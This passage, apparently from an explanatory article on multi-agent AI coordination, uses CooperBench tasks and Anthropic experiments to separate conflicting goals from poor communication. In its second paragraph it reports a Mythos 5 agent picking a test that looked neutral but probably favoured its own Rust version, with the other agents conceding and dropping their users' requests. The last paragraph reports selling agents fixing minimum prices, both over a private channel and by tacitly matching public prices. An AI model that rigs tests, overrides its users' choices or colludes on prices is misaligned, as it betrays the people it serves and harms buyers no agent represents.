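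Giving all the requests to one agent helps distinguish conflicting goals from poor communication. A single agent could order Darius's dinner without disappointing anyone, so a team that gets the order wrong has a communication problem. The same is true of the two features in a *CooperBench* task. A single agent would have to refuse someone's request for the computing budget, but Omar and Rosa have already offered to give way. If it received all three instructions to rewrite the program, it could only ask which one to follow. Better communication would stop the three separate agents from fighting, but the people who gave the instructions would still have to choose.

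Agents don't always leave that choice to their users. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test their versions of the program and keep the one that performed best. The agent writing in the Rust language looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The Rust version won, and the other two agents conceded, abandoning what their users had asked for.

An agreement between agents can also harm people whom none of them represents. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents sold goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list.
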